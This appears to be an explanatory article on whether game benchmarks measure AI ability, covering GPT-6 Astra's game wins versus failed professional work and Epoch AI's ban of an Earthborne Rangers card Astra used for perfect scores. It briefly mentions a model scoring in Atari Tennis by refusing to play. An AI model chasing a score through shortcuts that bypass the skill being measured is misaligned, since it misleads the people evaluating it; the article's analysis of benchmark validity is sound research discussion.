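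GPT-6 Astra had already won at NetHack and beaten the base difficulty of Slay the Spire in 98% of its runs, so skill at difficult games is evidently not enough to do this kind of job to a professional standard. One reason, according to Hong and colleagues, is that benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, which is especially true of games. A player knows immediately whether they have won, whereas a researcher planning a project has to decide what would count as a good result and may not find out for months whether that choice was right.

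The comparison also uses two different human standards. Outplaying novices or the median recruit is much easier than matching an organisation's paid specialists. Astra was still well behind top human players on the hardest Slay the Spire setting, so its results in games and at work are less contradictory than they seem.

All six models failed at the work, so the pass-or-fail results contain no differences to predict and can't show whether game scores predict performance at work. Researchers could compare game scores with average work grades instead, but with six models a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. A useful study would test many more models on both the games and the work, and check whether game scores add anything to what ordinary benchmarks already predict.

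### The card that Epoch AI banned

A score sometimes fails to measure the intended skill even inside the game. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra caused a sudden jump in EBR-bench results by relying heavily on one Earthborne Rangers card that lets a player bypass much of the game's fatigue management and travel planning. Astra earned a perfect score in more than half of its attempts this way, according to Epoch AI's page of reports by Benjamin Ou.

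On September 22, Epoch AI banned the card and removed it from all the reference material that models can read. It wanted to measure how well models learn a complex game, not whether they can find "one weird trick". A perfect score obtained without managing fatigue gives little information about whether the model learned to manage it. Frequent perfect scores also make further improvement impossible to measure.

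There are good reasons not to call the card a flaw. Astra broke no rule, and Epoch AI calls the approach legitimate. The best human participant also used the card, and nobody concluded that this person had failed to learn the game. Earlier models had played the card without realising its full potential, and when Epoch AI tested several other leading models with the card banned, their scores barely changed. Access to the card was clearly not enough, so Astra had to discover what the card could do and build a strategy around it. Models had conspicuously failed to show this kind of learning in July, when they kept using the same type of deck.

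Banning strategies after they succeed can also bias a benchmark. Researchers notice a shortcut when it produces a surprisingly high score, but overlook equally narrow strategies that score badly. If they remove each shortcut as soon as a model finds it, the test will be skewed towards showing that models can't master the game.

A model can play fairly and still get a score that doesn't measure the intended skill. Refusing to play in Atari's Tennis broke no rule, but no tennis player would regard it as skill. Astra's strategy also broke no rule, and it was good play by the standards of Earthborne Rangers, but it was poor evidence of the particular skills Epoch AI wanted to test. The ban is reasonable if the score is meant to represent fatigue management, travel and broad tactical learning, but a mistake if it is meant to show how well a model can find the strongest legal way to win.

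Epoch AI plans to run new models both with and without the card, which is the best way to serve both purposes, but its public charts show only the default setting, in which the card is banned. The ban also complicates the comparison with people. The human participants finished playing in August, when the card was still legal, so the chart's line for the best human includes the card's benefits, while the new models shown there have to play without it.
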